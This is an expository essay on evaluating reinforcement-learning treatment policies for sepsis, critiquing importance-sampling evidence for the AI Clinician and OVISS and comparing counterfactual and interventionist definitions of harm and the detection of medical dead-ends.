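*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) gave two pieces of evidence for its system, the AI Clinician. Importance sampling estimated a reliably higher value for the system's treatment choices than for doctors', and in a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. Neither is convincing, and some of the best reasons for doubt appeared earlier that year in a paper by Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's designers.

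Lower mortality among patients whose dose matched the recommended one is weak evidence that the recommendation was safe. When researchers plot mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, they often get a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the two doses match. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this curve for their learned policy, for a policy that picked doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. For the never-treat policy, the gap is the dose given, so the curve shows only that patients who receive large doses are sicker. The other two curves resemble it because most of the dose levels were so much smaller than the largest doses given that recommending one was nearly the same as recommending no treatment.

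Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their version of the plot. It used each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They replaced it with a plot of the total gap, which fixes that flaw but not the confounding.

The importance-sampling evidence is harder to judge. Gottesman and colleagues found that one version of the method ranked never treating anybody above both their learned policy and the doctors' decisions. This happened because only patients who received no fluid and no vasopressor match a never-treat policy, and they are mostly the healthier ones. In theory, any severely ill patients who went untreated would receive large weights to correct for this, but there may be none. In the drug example, if doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, every untreated patient would be a mild case.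 The version of the method that divides by the total weight would then estimate mortality without the drug at 15%, when the true figure is 37.5%.

Jeter and colleagues also found that the never-treat policy usually beat the doctors, and argued that the AI Clinician's high score could have the same cause. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the method had kept only the healthiest patients when it evaluated the never-treat policy. They argued that this did not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, whereas a bias towards untreated patients would make it mostly recommend no treatment. They added that the doctors' behaviour was closer to never treating than the AI Clinician's was, yet scored lowest of the three policies.

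This reply shows that the AI Clinician hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that the patients who matched its recommendations were typical, as the evaluation requires. The comparison with doctors doesn't show this either, because every patient's treatment matches what doctors did, so every patient has a weight of 1. The doctors' score therefore comes from the whole cohort, while the other two scores come only from the patients who happened to match.

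Komorowski and colleagues had stronger objections on other points. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, so their attempt left out decisions about whether to start treatment. Jeter and colleagues also argued that the nearly two-thirds of patients who never received a vasopressor did not need the system. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this treats doctors as the gold standard. They conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the system could have learned some incorrect decisions.

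Luo and colleagues later ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, comparing learned policies with a network trained to imitate doctors and with naive policies, such as giving random doses or always giving the maximum dose. In one set of tests, the reward came from an early-warning score based on vital signs, and values nearer to zero were better. The doctors' actual treatment scored −4.39. Importance sampling gave random doses a better score, −3.84, and a method that combines importance sampling with a model gave the maximum-dose policy −0.19. Nobody believes that giving every patient the maximum dose is better medicine, so these scores discredit the evaluation methods.

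The learned policies' rankings also changed with the reward. One algorithm did best when the reward used the early-warning score, and another when it used survival. When the reward used organ failure, every learned policy won fewer comparisons than the network that imitated doctors. A researcher who reports only one reward and one evaluation method could make almost any of these policies look best. Luo and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning promising, and they found patient groups in which a learned policy beat the imitation network on nearly every measure.

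### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), known as OVISS, presents a rule for when to add vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors may use when norepinephrine isn't enough. There is little trial evidence on this timing. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or not. The team derived it from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

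The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors started it in 31%, and at a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The rule scored better than the doctors on weighted importance sampling. Three simple rules, including one that started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, scored worse than the doctors. In a separate regression that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

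This is much better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because the rule chooses between two options instead of 25 and the researchers ran several checks for confounding. But treatment that matches the rule is still uncommon. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, the timing matched to the hour in only 338. The rule never recommended vasopressin for another 1,333 patients. So at most about 1,670 of the 10,217 patients can have been treated as the rule recommended throughout, and most of them may never have received the drug.

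Doctors give vasopressin to sicker patients, so confounding by indication would normally make a rule like this look worse. But unrecorded factors could also make it look better. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival. Doctors may also have withheld vasopressin from some patients because they had decided not to escalate treatment. The data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors drained or removed it.

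The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both matching the rule and dying, each by a risk ratio of about 1.46. For the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, the E-value is about 1.27. Unrecorded factors this strong are plausible in intensive care, where a delay in draining an abscess can decide whether a patient lives.

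The result also depends on analytic choices unrelated to the patients. When the researchers discounted later rewards slightly more heavily, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1. The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

OVISS shows that doctors differ in when they start vasopressin, and that patients treated as the rule recommends survived more often after adjustment for what the records contain. These findings justify a trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues call for, but they don't show that following the rule would save lives or that a doctor who waited made an unsafe decision. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning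 makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's review, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, although they didn't test this rule.

Recorded factors can also bias an evaluation, and an E-value covers only unrecorded ones. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied a learned policy for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using data from 44,894 Korean patients. The reward depended mainly on patients' disability after three months, and a standard evaluation using a fitted model found a statistically significant advantage over doctors (p = 0.0002). But patients who arrive with severe strokes tend to stay disabled, and pre-treatment data predicted about 70% of the variation in disability. When Rhee subtracted these predictions from the reward, the advantage shrank by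 three-quarters and was no longer significant (p = 0.29).

In principle, the subtraction shouldn't have mattered, because both policies are evaluated on the same patients and anything fixed before treatment should cancel out of the comparison. The drop suggests that the evaluation had counted differences in how ill the patients were as an effect of the policy. This is one preprint on one stroke registry. Still, the policy made only two decisions per patient and the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 people, so a short sequence of decisions doesn't guarantee enough usable data.

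### What a randomised trial would settle

A trial could randomly assign patients to treatment guided by a policy or to usual care. Random assignment would prevent reasons for treatment, recorded or not, from biasing the comparison. If fewer patients died under the policy, by more than chance would explain, the policy would be better on average for patients like those in the trial.

A trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% probability of detecting a fall in mortality from 42% to 40%, whereas the CLOVERS trial had 1,563 patients in total.

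Even a perfectly run trial wouldn't show which decisions harmed which patients. Suppose 420 of 1,000 patients die under usual care and 400 of 1,000 die under the AI's policy. The policy may have saved 20 people and killed nobody, or saved 70 and killed 50. Trial data can put limits on the number killed, but they can't identify those patients.

A policy's average outcome can also hide a harmful recommendation. If the policy gives a dangerous dose in a situation that affects 1% of patients, and the dose kills a fifth of them, it adds two deaths per thousand patients. A policy that prevents 22 deaths per thousand elsewhere would still reduce deaths by 20 per thousand overall, and the dangerous dose would remain in use. Researchers could test that decision in a separate trial, but they would first have to suspect it among the AI Clinician's 18,750 combinations of patient state and dose.

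## Defining harm by what would have happened otherwise

A policy that lowers the death rate may still kill some patients. Counting them requires a definition of harm that applies to a single patient. The usual definition is counterfactual, meaning that a treatment harms a patient who would have done better under a stated alternative, such as no treatment or usual care. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this kind of definition as the most widely accepted one in philosophy, ethics and law.

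### Potential outcomes

Every patient who might receive a treatment has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. If 1 stands for recovery and 0 for no recovery, there are four kinds of patient:

| With treatment, Y(1) | Without treatment, Y(0) | Effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None, the patient recovers either way |
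| 0 | 0 | None, the patient recovers neither way |
| 1 | 0 | Benefit |
| 0 | 1 | Harm |

Nobody observes both outcomes in the same patient. When a treated patient dies, the doctor learns that Y(1) is 0, but not whether the patient would have died anyway. Giving a survivor the alternative later doesn't reveal the missing outcome, because the illness has changed by then. Randomisation removes confounding by indication, but each patient in a trial still receives only one of the two treatments.

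### The fraction negatively affected

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of patients in the last row of the table, which he calls the fraction negatively affected (FNA):

FNA = P(Y(1) = 0, Y(0) = 1)

Suppose a trial is so large that chance hardly matters, and 70% of treated patients recover compared with 60% of untreated ones. The treatment might help 10 patients in every 100 and harm nobody. It might also help 40 and harm 30:

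| Patients per 100 | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 60 | 30 |
| Recover only if treated | 10 | 40 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 30 |
| Recover neither way | 30 | 0 |

Both columns give 70 recoveries with treatment and 60 without, so the trial can't distinguish them. The share harmed can't exceed 30%, because every harmed patient is among the 30 who fail to recover when treated. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ is the rate without it, the limits are

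max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ FNA ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

These limits are sharp, meaning every value between them fits the data. A bigger trial would measure p₁ and p₀ more precisely, but the interval from 0 to 30% would remain.

The earlier AI policy that lowered deaths from 420 to 400 per thousand could have killed anywhere from 0 to 400 patients per thousand. The formula is more informative when a treatment makes the average worse. In the FEAST trial, about 10.5% of children died with a rapid infusion of fluid and 7.3% without one. If we ignore sampling error, the infusion killed between 3.2% and 10.5% of the children who received it.

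### Narrowing the interval

Patient covariates, such as age or severity of illness, can narrow the interval. Kallus calculates the limits separately for each group of similar patients and then averages them. Suppose half the patients in the 70% and 60% example are mildly ill and half are severely ill:

| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 5% to 10% |
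| Severe | 50% | 25% | 0% to 25% |
| All | 70% | 60% | 2.5% to 17.5% |

The interval has shrunk from 30 points to 15 and no longer includes zero. If the data come from patient records instead of a trial, unrecorded factors can still bias its limits. Kallus proves that the interval shrinks to a single number only if, in every group where the treatment choice matters, the outcome of at least one option is certain; hardly any treatment for sepsis is that predictable.

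Using the covariates to treat only the severe patients would be an obvious improvement. But the lower limit would then return to zero, because treatment improves the average outcome in the only group that receives it. An evaluator can therefore use these limits to prove that a badly targeted treatment harms people, but not that a well-targeted one does.

Analysts can narrow the interval further by assuming something about how the two potential outcomes relate. The most drastic option is to assume that the treatment never harms anyone, which assumes the answer. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, instead use ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes. Their formula is

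FNA = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)).

If ρ is zero in the 70% and 60% example, exactly 18% of patients are harmed. If ρ is zero or higher, at most 18% are harmed. If an expert judges that ρ lies between 0 and 0.5, the range is about 7% to 18%. Assuming that ρ isn't negative in mild patients or in severe patients, taken separately, gives a range of 2.5% to 11%.

Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine, because a patient's underlying health affects both the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. Healthier patients tend to recover with or without the drug. This is reasonable for many drugs but less convincing for fluid in sepsis. Extra fluid may save patients who are short of it and would otherwise have died, and injure patients who already have enough and would otherwise have recovered. This would lower the correlation and could make it negative.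 Nobody can check, because only one of the two outcomes can be observed in each patient.

### Making an algorithm avoid harm

Richens and colleagues want AI systems to consider counterfactual harm when choosing treatments. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

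| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A system that considers only survival, such as the AI Clinician, can't choose between the treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

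Their definition also covers outcomes that are better or worse by degrees. Let U be the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is for the patient. The harm done by action a, after outcome y, is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where y* is an outcome that might have followed the default action, such as no treatment, and P(y* | a, y) is its probability given what actually happened. The maximum ensures that the sum includes only cases in which the patient would have done better. When the outcome is simply survival or death, expected harm is the same as the fraction negatively affected.

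To make an algorithm avoid harm, they replace U with

V = U − λh,

where λ, the harm aversion, sets how much extra weight harm receives. With λ at 0, the algorithm is indifferent between the two treatments. With any positive λ, it chooses Treatment 1. The preference has a price, however. With λ at 1, Treatment 2 scores 80 − 10 = 70, so the algorithm would rather use a harmless treatment that saves 71% of patients. It would accept nine more deaths per hundred patients to avoid ten that the treatment causes.

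Survival data alone aren't enough to calculate h. A trial would report 80% survival for both treatments and 50% without treatment, and those rates are consistent with any h from 0 to 20% for either treatment. To calculate h exactly, the algorithm needs a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each patient's outcome depends on the treatment and on chance.

A designer might try to avoid considering what would have happened otherwise by deducting extra points for every death after Treatment 2. But if new formulations reversed the two drugs' effects, so that Treatment 1 was the one that killed patients, the deduction would steer the algorithm towards the more harmful drug. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on what actually happened, some such change would lead the algorithm to make harmful choices. They don't establish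 how likely that change is.

They demonstrate the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. With λ at 0 the best dose is 19.3 mg, and with λ at 100 it is 17.3 mg. A small reduction from the best dose cuts expected harm by half and lowers the average improvement by 0.2%. A larger reduction cuts harm by 90% and lowers the average improvement by 2%.

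These percentages are relative, so they can make the trade-off look better than it is. It takes a λ of 100 to move the dose by 2 mg, so expected harm was probably small to begin with. Utility in the demonstration also leaves out side effects, so "harm" here means only that symptoms would have been milder without the drug. The calculation assumes that the chance part of a patient's result would have been the same at a dose of zero, which the trials can't test.

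### The choice of default

Richens and colleagues suggest that the default should fit the question. A placebo is the natural comparison for measuring the harm from a medicine, while standard clinical practice is the natural comparison for identifying negligent decisions. The same decision can count as harmful under one default but not the other.

Suppose a patient with sepsis would die without treatment but recover fully with usual care. An AI system recommends a dose that saves the patient but leaves permanent kidney damage. The system has helped the patient compared with no treatment, but harmed them compared with usual care.

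If the default is no treatment, failing to treat can never count as harm. For Agent X, from the earlier comparison, only the one overdose could count, not the 20 hours it left untreated. With usual care as the default, failing to treat can count as harm, but only where doctors would have acted. As with agreement rates, a mistake that doctors and the AI system share then counts as harmless.

The default can also favour whatever treatment a hospital already uses. Treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment, but suppose the hospital's standard is Treatment 2. If the patients Treatment 2 kills are no different from the rest, 16% of patients would die under Treatment 1 but survive under Treatment 2, so switching to Treatment 1 would harm them. If Treatment 1 were the standard, switching to Treatment 2 would also harm 16%.

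Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed using a level of wellbeing as the default, instead of an action. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action is harmful in the simplest cases if it leaves the person below that level and another action would have left them better off. The dose that damaged the patient's kidneys was harmful if the level is full health, but harmless if it is survival, even though usual care would have been better. An evaluator can then say that a doctor who achieved an adequate result did no harm by missing a perfect one, but someone has to decide what is adequate.

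Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition labels some harmless actions harmful. They also consider it too hard to compute except in simple models, so it would not be usable for their own aripiprazole example. Both definitions require an evaluator to choose a default, and readers can't interpret a harm rate unless that default is published with it.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

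Choosing a default is harder when there are more than two treatments, because a new treatment may later become the standard. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that a series of apparently safe switches can end with a treatment that leaves most patients worse off than the first one would have.

Their invented example concerns people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing active disease. It ranks six outcomes from worst to best and gives the results of three options:

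| Outcome, worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit the half of patients they cure, since the best untreated outcome is latent infection. The other half end up with a resistant infection, which is better only for those who would otherwise have died. Strong antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. They satisfy the rule that a treatment should be adopted if it helps at least as many people as it harms.

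Weak antibiotics pass the same test when compared with strong ones. They help the half of patients who would have developed the worse kind of resistance, and may help up to another sixth by curing them without side effects. The rule therefore switches to weak antibiotics.

But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. Five-sixths end up with a resistant infection, and most of them would have had only latent tuberculosis without treatment. The rule is therefore intransitive, because it allows both steps but would not allow a direct switch from no treatment to weak antibiotics.

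Sawant and Stensrud explain that the rule counts how many patients gain or lose, but not by how much. It treats being spared nausea as equal to being spared death. They recommend choosing the treatment with the highest average utility. This can't produce a circular ranking, because each treatment has a single score, but the choice then depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, strong antibiotics rank first and giving no treatment ranks last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

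Richens and colleagues have a good reply, because their definition measures the size of each loss. Under their objective, a switch is worthwhile only if the gain in average utility is at least λ times the expected harm. If two switches in a row pass this test, switching directly from the first option to the third must pass it too, because the average gains add up and no patient can lose more in the direct switch than the sum of their losses in the two steps. In the example, if each outcome's rank serves as its utility, all three options average 3.5 points, so any positive λ rules out the first switch.

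The objection therefore defeats rules that count harmed patients, including rules based on the fraction negatively affected when there are several treatments and more than two outcomes, but not a measure that weighs each loss by its size. Calculating that measure still requires the joint distribution of potential outcomes, and Sawant and Stensrud note that the bounds on it tend to be uninformative when outcomes come in degrees.

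### Do decisions need individual counterfactuals?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". They mainly criticize Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who argue that good treatment decisions need the probabilities of individual benefit and harm.

The dispute centres on an invented example. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, where men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug:

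| Men outside the trial | Recover | Don't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 49% | 21% |
| Decline it | 21% | 9% |

Combining the two sources shows exactly what share of men the drug saves and what share it harms, which the trial alone can't. In the trial, 21% of men recover without the drug. Outside the trial, men who decline the drug and recover also make up 21% of all men. They account for every recovery that would occur if no one took the drug, so none of the men who choose to take it would recover without it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who decline the drug would recover if they took it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%.

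The trial results are the same for women, but women made different choices outside the trial, which implies that the drug saves 28% of women and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that the trial's averages don't show a difference that matters for treatment.

Dawid and Senn consider a cautious doctor who treats only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. For men the ratio is 49 to 21, or about 2.3, so the doctor withholds the drug, and the recovery rate among men falls from 49% to 21%. Treating whenever the drug raises the recovery rate maximises recoveries, so any rule that leads to a different decision must result in fewer. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical.

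The argument also applies to a case that Wu and colleagues use to defend the counterfactual side. In one group of patients, a drug saves 80% and kills 20%. In another, it saves 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. The drug raises survival by 60 percentage points in both groups, and Wu and colleagues say that doctors should think carefully before using it in the first. But if doctors withheld the drug from the first group, 80 in every hundred patients would die instead of 20.

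A better reply for Mueller and Pearl is that knowledge of harm shows where to look for improvements. If a drug kills 20% of the patients in a group, finding out who they are could save them. If it harms nobody, there is less to gain from such a search. In the men's example, a doctor could ask each patient what he would choose, treat those who want the drug and leave the others untreated. The recovery rate would rise to 70%.

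Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, accept that the harm in this example is real but argue that finding it doesn't require counterfactuals. Among men who would decline the drug, 70% recover without it and none recover with it, so the average effect in that group shows the harm. They prove more generally that, with two treatments and two outcomes, if trial data and matching data on patients' own choices imply that the drug harms some patients, it must also worsen the average outcome either for those who would choose it or for those who wouldn't.

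The proof requires that people inside and outside the trial be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider implausible. They point to TARGET, an arthritis study with two nearly identical halves that both tested the drug lumiracoxib. The patients in the two halves differed at the outset, and so did the results among those who took lumiracoxib. A trial and a set of hospital records are even less likely to match than two halves of one study.

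Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist. If surviving sepsis depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a particular patient on another dose. Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals with imaginary numbers, which are useful in calculations about real quantities. This comparison supports using counterfactuals in analysis more than it supports publishing a count of harmed patients, which readers will take to describe real people.

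### What "do no harm" should mean

Some statisticians have read the medical maxim "first, do no harm" as an instruction to give counterfactual harm extra weight. On this reading, killing a patient with a treatment is worse than letting a patient die by withholding it, so errors of commission count for more than errors of omission. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that medical ethics doesn't support this reading.

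Tom Beauchamp and James Childress write in a standard textbook that doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm as well as harm itself. When outcomes are uncertain, their standard is whether the doctor took due care. Suppose trials find that two treatments work equally well on average, and a doctor picks one. Some patients may die who would have survived on the other treatment, but the doctor has still taken due care. If "do no harm" means taking due care, it can't mean avoiding all counterfactual harm.

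Sarvet and Stensrud instead propose "interventionist harm". A decision is harmful in this sense if the patient's expected utility is lower with the chosen treatment than with the alternative, given the patient's features that the doctor can use. These must be measured beforehand, and it must be known whether the treatment helps or hurts on average for patients who have them.

In the earlier example, doctors withheld a helpful drug from 20 patients with severe sepsis. Under the interventionist definition, all 20 decisions were harmful, whether or not the patient survived. Under the counterfactual definition, with treatment as the default, only some were harmful, and nobody can say which. An evaluator who wants to label individual decisions therefore has to use the interventionist definition.

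Sarvet and Stensrud add two practical arguments, although they say they aren't promoting either approach. A policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths than one that only minimises deaths. Patients will also almost never learn whether the policy harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check its record by observation.

The best defence of giving harm extra weight is moral. Many people believe that a doctor who kills one patient to save another has done something wrong, even though the number of deaths is the same. Someone who holds this view can accept that a policy based on it leads to more deaths and still think patients are entitled to that policy. But Sarvet and Stensrud's point about evidence still applies, because a hospital that adopted the policy couldn't show its patients that it was doing what it promised.

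The interventionist definition works only when we know which treatment is better on average for patients like this one. FEAST established this for rapid infusions in severely ill children with fever, but CLOVERS didn't settle the choice between restrictive and liberal fluid in adults. Neither definition can identify the unsafe decision in the middle range of doses.

### When a tool makes the expert worse

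Under a narrower definition, a decision-support tool harms patients when it leads experts to make errors they would have avoided on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that give an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. The list helps if it removes tempting wrong answers, but does harm if it leaves out the right answer when the expert would have chosen it unaided.

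They estimate this harm before anyone uses the tool. Suppose a dermatologist working alone correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 skin conditions, and the tool's list would omit the correct diagnosis in 6 of those 80. Suppose also that an expert who would find the correct diagnosis alone still finds it whenever the shorter list includes it. The harm rate is then exactly 6%. No experiment can verify this second assumption, because it compares the same expert's judgements on the same case with and without the list.

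Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right answer don't lower experts' success rate on average, but it gives only a range for the harm rate. If the list includes the correct diagnosis in 15 of the 20 cases that the dermatologist got wrong, the harm rate is between 6% and 21%. Designers can then adjust the lists' length to keep the estimated harm below a chosen limit, although Straitouri and colleagues find a trade-off between limiting harm and improving accuracy.

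The method needs a correct answer for every case, so it suits diagnoses that a biopsy can later confirm, but not a tool that offers doctors a short list of fluid and vasopressor doses.

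## Deriving unsafe states and actions from patient records

The correct doses of fluids and vasopressors are not known, but hospitals have records of thousands of patients who received these treatments. Researchers have tried to use these records to define "unsafe" without asking experts to write rules. One approach bars doses that doctors rarely give to similar patients. Another, called medical dead-ends, looks for conditions from which patients can't recover and for the treatments that lead to them.

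### Barring what doctors rarely do

The AI Clinician could recommend only doses that doctors had given fairly often in the same state. Without this restriction, if doctors had given a dose to only two patients in a state and both survived, the algorithm might estimate a survival rate of 100% and recommend that dose to everyone in that state.

The restriction still allowed doses that doctors rarely chose. In nearly a third of states, the recommended dose matched no more than 5% of doctors' decisions. Even a dose above 5% can be an unusual choice, because doctors choosing at random among the 25 doses would have picked each one 4% of the time.

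An action that doctors rarely take may be the right one. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors treating sepsis gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. The AI Clinician recommends low doses for many more patients. In its defence, Komorowski and colleagues cite a 2019 randomised trial in which giving a vasopressor earlier than usual brought shock under control more often. Better control of shock doesn't guarantee better survival, but a strict ban on rare doses could have ruled out early treatment before anyone tested it. Komorowski and colleagues also say that algorithms may point to treatments that are "new or infrequent", which is hard to reconcile with restricting the algorithm to frequent ones.

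A common action may also be harmful. Komorowski and colleagues write that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which may damage organs and reduce long-term survival. A rule based on frequency would count this as safe because it is common.

The rule gives even stranger results when an evaluator applies it to doctors' decisions. Suppose that in one state, doctors give each of five doses 12% of the time and each of the other 20 doses 2% of the time. With a cut-off of 5%, the rule counts 40% of their decisions as unsafe simply because doctors disagree. When a dose is rare, it mostly means that the records contain little evidence about it. This is a good reason to stop an AI system from recommending the dose, but not to call a doctor's decision to give it unsafe.

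An action's frequency also doesn't show what it will lead to. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on robot control, proves that two actions can be equally likely and have the same immediate cost even though only one leaves a safe way to finish the task. A rule based only on likelihood and immediate cost can't distinguish between them.

### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for dead-ends in sepsis records. They define a dead-end as a state from which death is certain, whatever treatment follows. A patient may live for hours or days after entering one, but every later state is also a dead-end. They also define a rescue state, from which recovery is certain if doctors give the right treatment at every step. A bad decision can take a patient out of a rescue state.

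Their security condition limits how often a policy may choose a treatment that could lead to a dead-end. Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a in state s takes the patient into a dead-end at the next step, and F_D(s, a) the probability that the patient dies at that step. For any λ between 0 and 1,

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ,

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

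Hospital records don't mark dead-ends, so nobody can calculate P_D directly. Fatemi and colleagues instead train two value functions. The death function, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. With no discount for delay, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable risk of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. They prove that, for any given state and treatment, this risk has three parts:

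−Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D,

where M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both a dead-end and death at this step but dies later despite the best treatment. M_D can't be negative, so a policy meets the security condition if it never chooses a treatment with a probability above 1 + Q_D(s, a).

The recovery function, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and gives the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every patient eventually either dies or recovers, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D and adds no information. Fatemi and colleagues train both because estimates from limited data contain errors, and each function provides a check on the other.

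Suppose a doctor must choose between more fluid and a vasopressor for a patient with sepsis. In this invented example, a patient who avoids both a dead-end and death in the next four hours has a 10% chance of dying later under the best treatment:

| | More fluid | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Dies within four hours (F_D) | 10% | 2% |
| Enters a dead-end (P_D) | 20% | 3% |
| Avoids both but dies later (M_D) | 7% | 9.5% |
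| Lowest achievable risk of death (−Q_D) | 37% | 14.5% |
| Most often a policy may choose it (1 + Q_D) | 63% | 85.5% |

Fluid more than doubles the risk of death, yet a policy could choose it 63% of the time and still meet the security condition. The condition limits how often a policy can choose each treatment, based on how dangerous that treatment is and regardless of whether a safer one is available. In a dead-end, the limit is zero for every treatment, including doing nothing, so no policy can meet the condition. Because the condition applies to how often a policy makes a choice, an evaluator still needs a cut-off for Q_D and Q_R to label a single decision.

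Killian told MIT News that learning what to avoid takes less data than learning the best treatment. All paths from a dead-end lead to death, so in principle the algorithm can learn the dead-end's value without accurately estimating every other path a patient might take. But the proof assumes that the estimates aren't too optimistic, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for neural networks.

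### Warnings before death

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 adults with sepsis from the Boston database used for the AI Clinician. They kept the same 25 doses and four-hour blocks. Of these adults, 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. A third neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, replacing the AI Clinician's 750 clusters. They tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whose records they hadn't used for training.

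A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is at or below −0.25 and its Q_R is at or below 0.75. A state gets one if its median Q_D and Q_R across all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. The yellow flag has looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. In the invented example, fluid would get a red flag and the vasopressor would get none.

A true dead-end has a Q_D of −1, so these thresholds catch many states that are far from hopeless. Even the 25% risk isn't reliable as a probability, because the researchers oversampled deaths during training. Fatemi and colleagues caution that red flags aren't exact dead-ends. They also chose the thresholds from histograms of test patients, so the error rates below are probably somewhat flattering. The table gives the share of patients with a red flag at each point before the end of their record:

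| Hours before the end | Treatment, survivors | Treatment, non-survivors | State, survivors | State, non-survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 22.0% |

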